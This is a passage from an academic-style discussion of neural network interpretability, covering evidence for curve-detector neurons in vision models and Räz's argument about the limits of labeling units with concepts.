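The same group proposed the description and carried out most of the tests. Others have since reported results that agree with theirs, but using methods borrowed from them. Gorton followed Cammarata and colleagues in testing the same network with drawn curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies their way of measuring tuning to a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and reports second-layer features that each respond to curves at a specific angle and together cover the whole range. This is better evidence that curve detectors are common than Olah and colleagues had in 2020, when they called their own evidence of similar features across networks anecdotal.

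Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that when a program labels units from a fixed list, the best label on the list may still be a bad one. He draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best of a limited set of explanations may be the best of a bad lot. Räz adds that letting people name the concept instead leaves another problem, because where we see an aeroplane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He thinks that combining methods and using synthetic datasets can overcome such problems to some extent.

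The work on curves supports him on both points. Researchers could use drawings to test "clocks", "edges" and "angles" separately, just as one could test an aeroplane against a shiny tube. But they drew curves because they already suspected that the neuron detected curves, and they varied radius and orientation because people describe curves in those terms. If the neuron also responded to some property of photographs that nobody had thought to vary, the drawings would not have revealed it. The small weights might reveal it, but only if somebody worked out what they do together.
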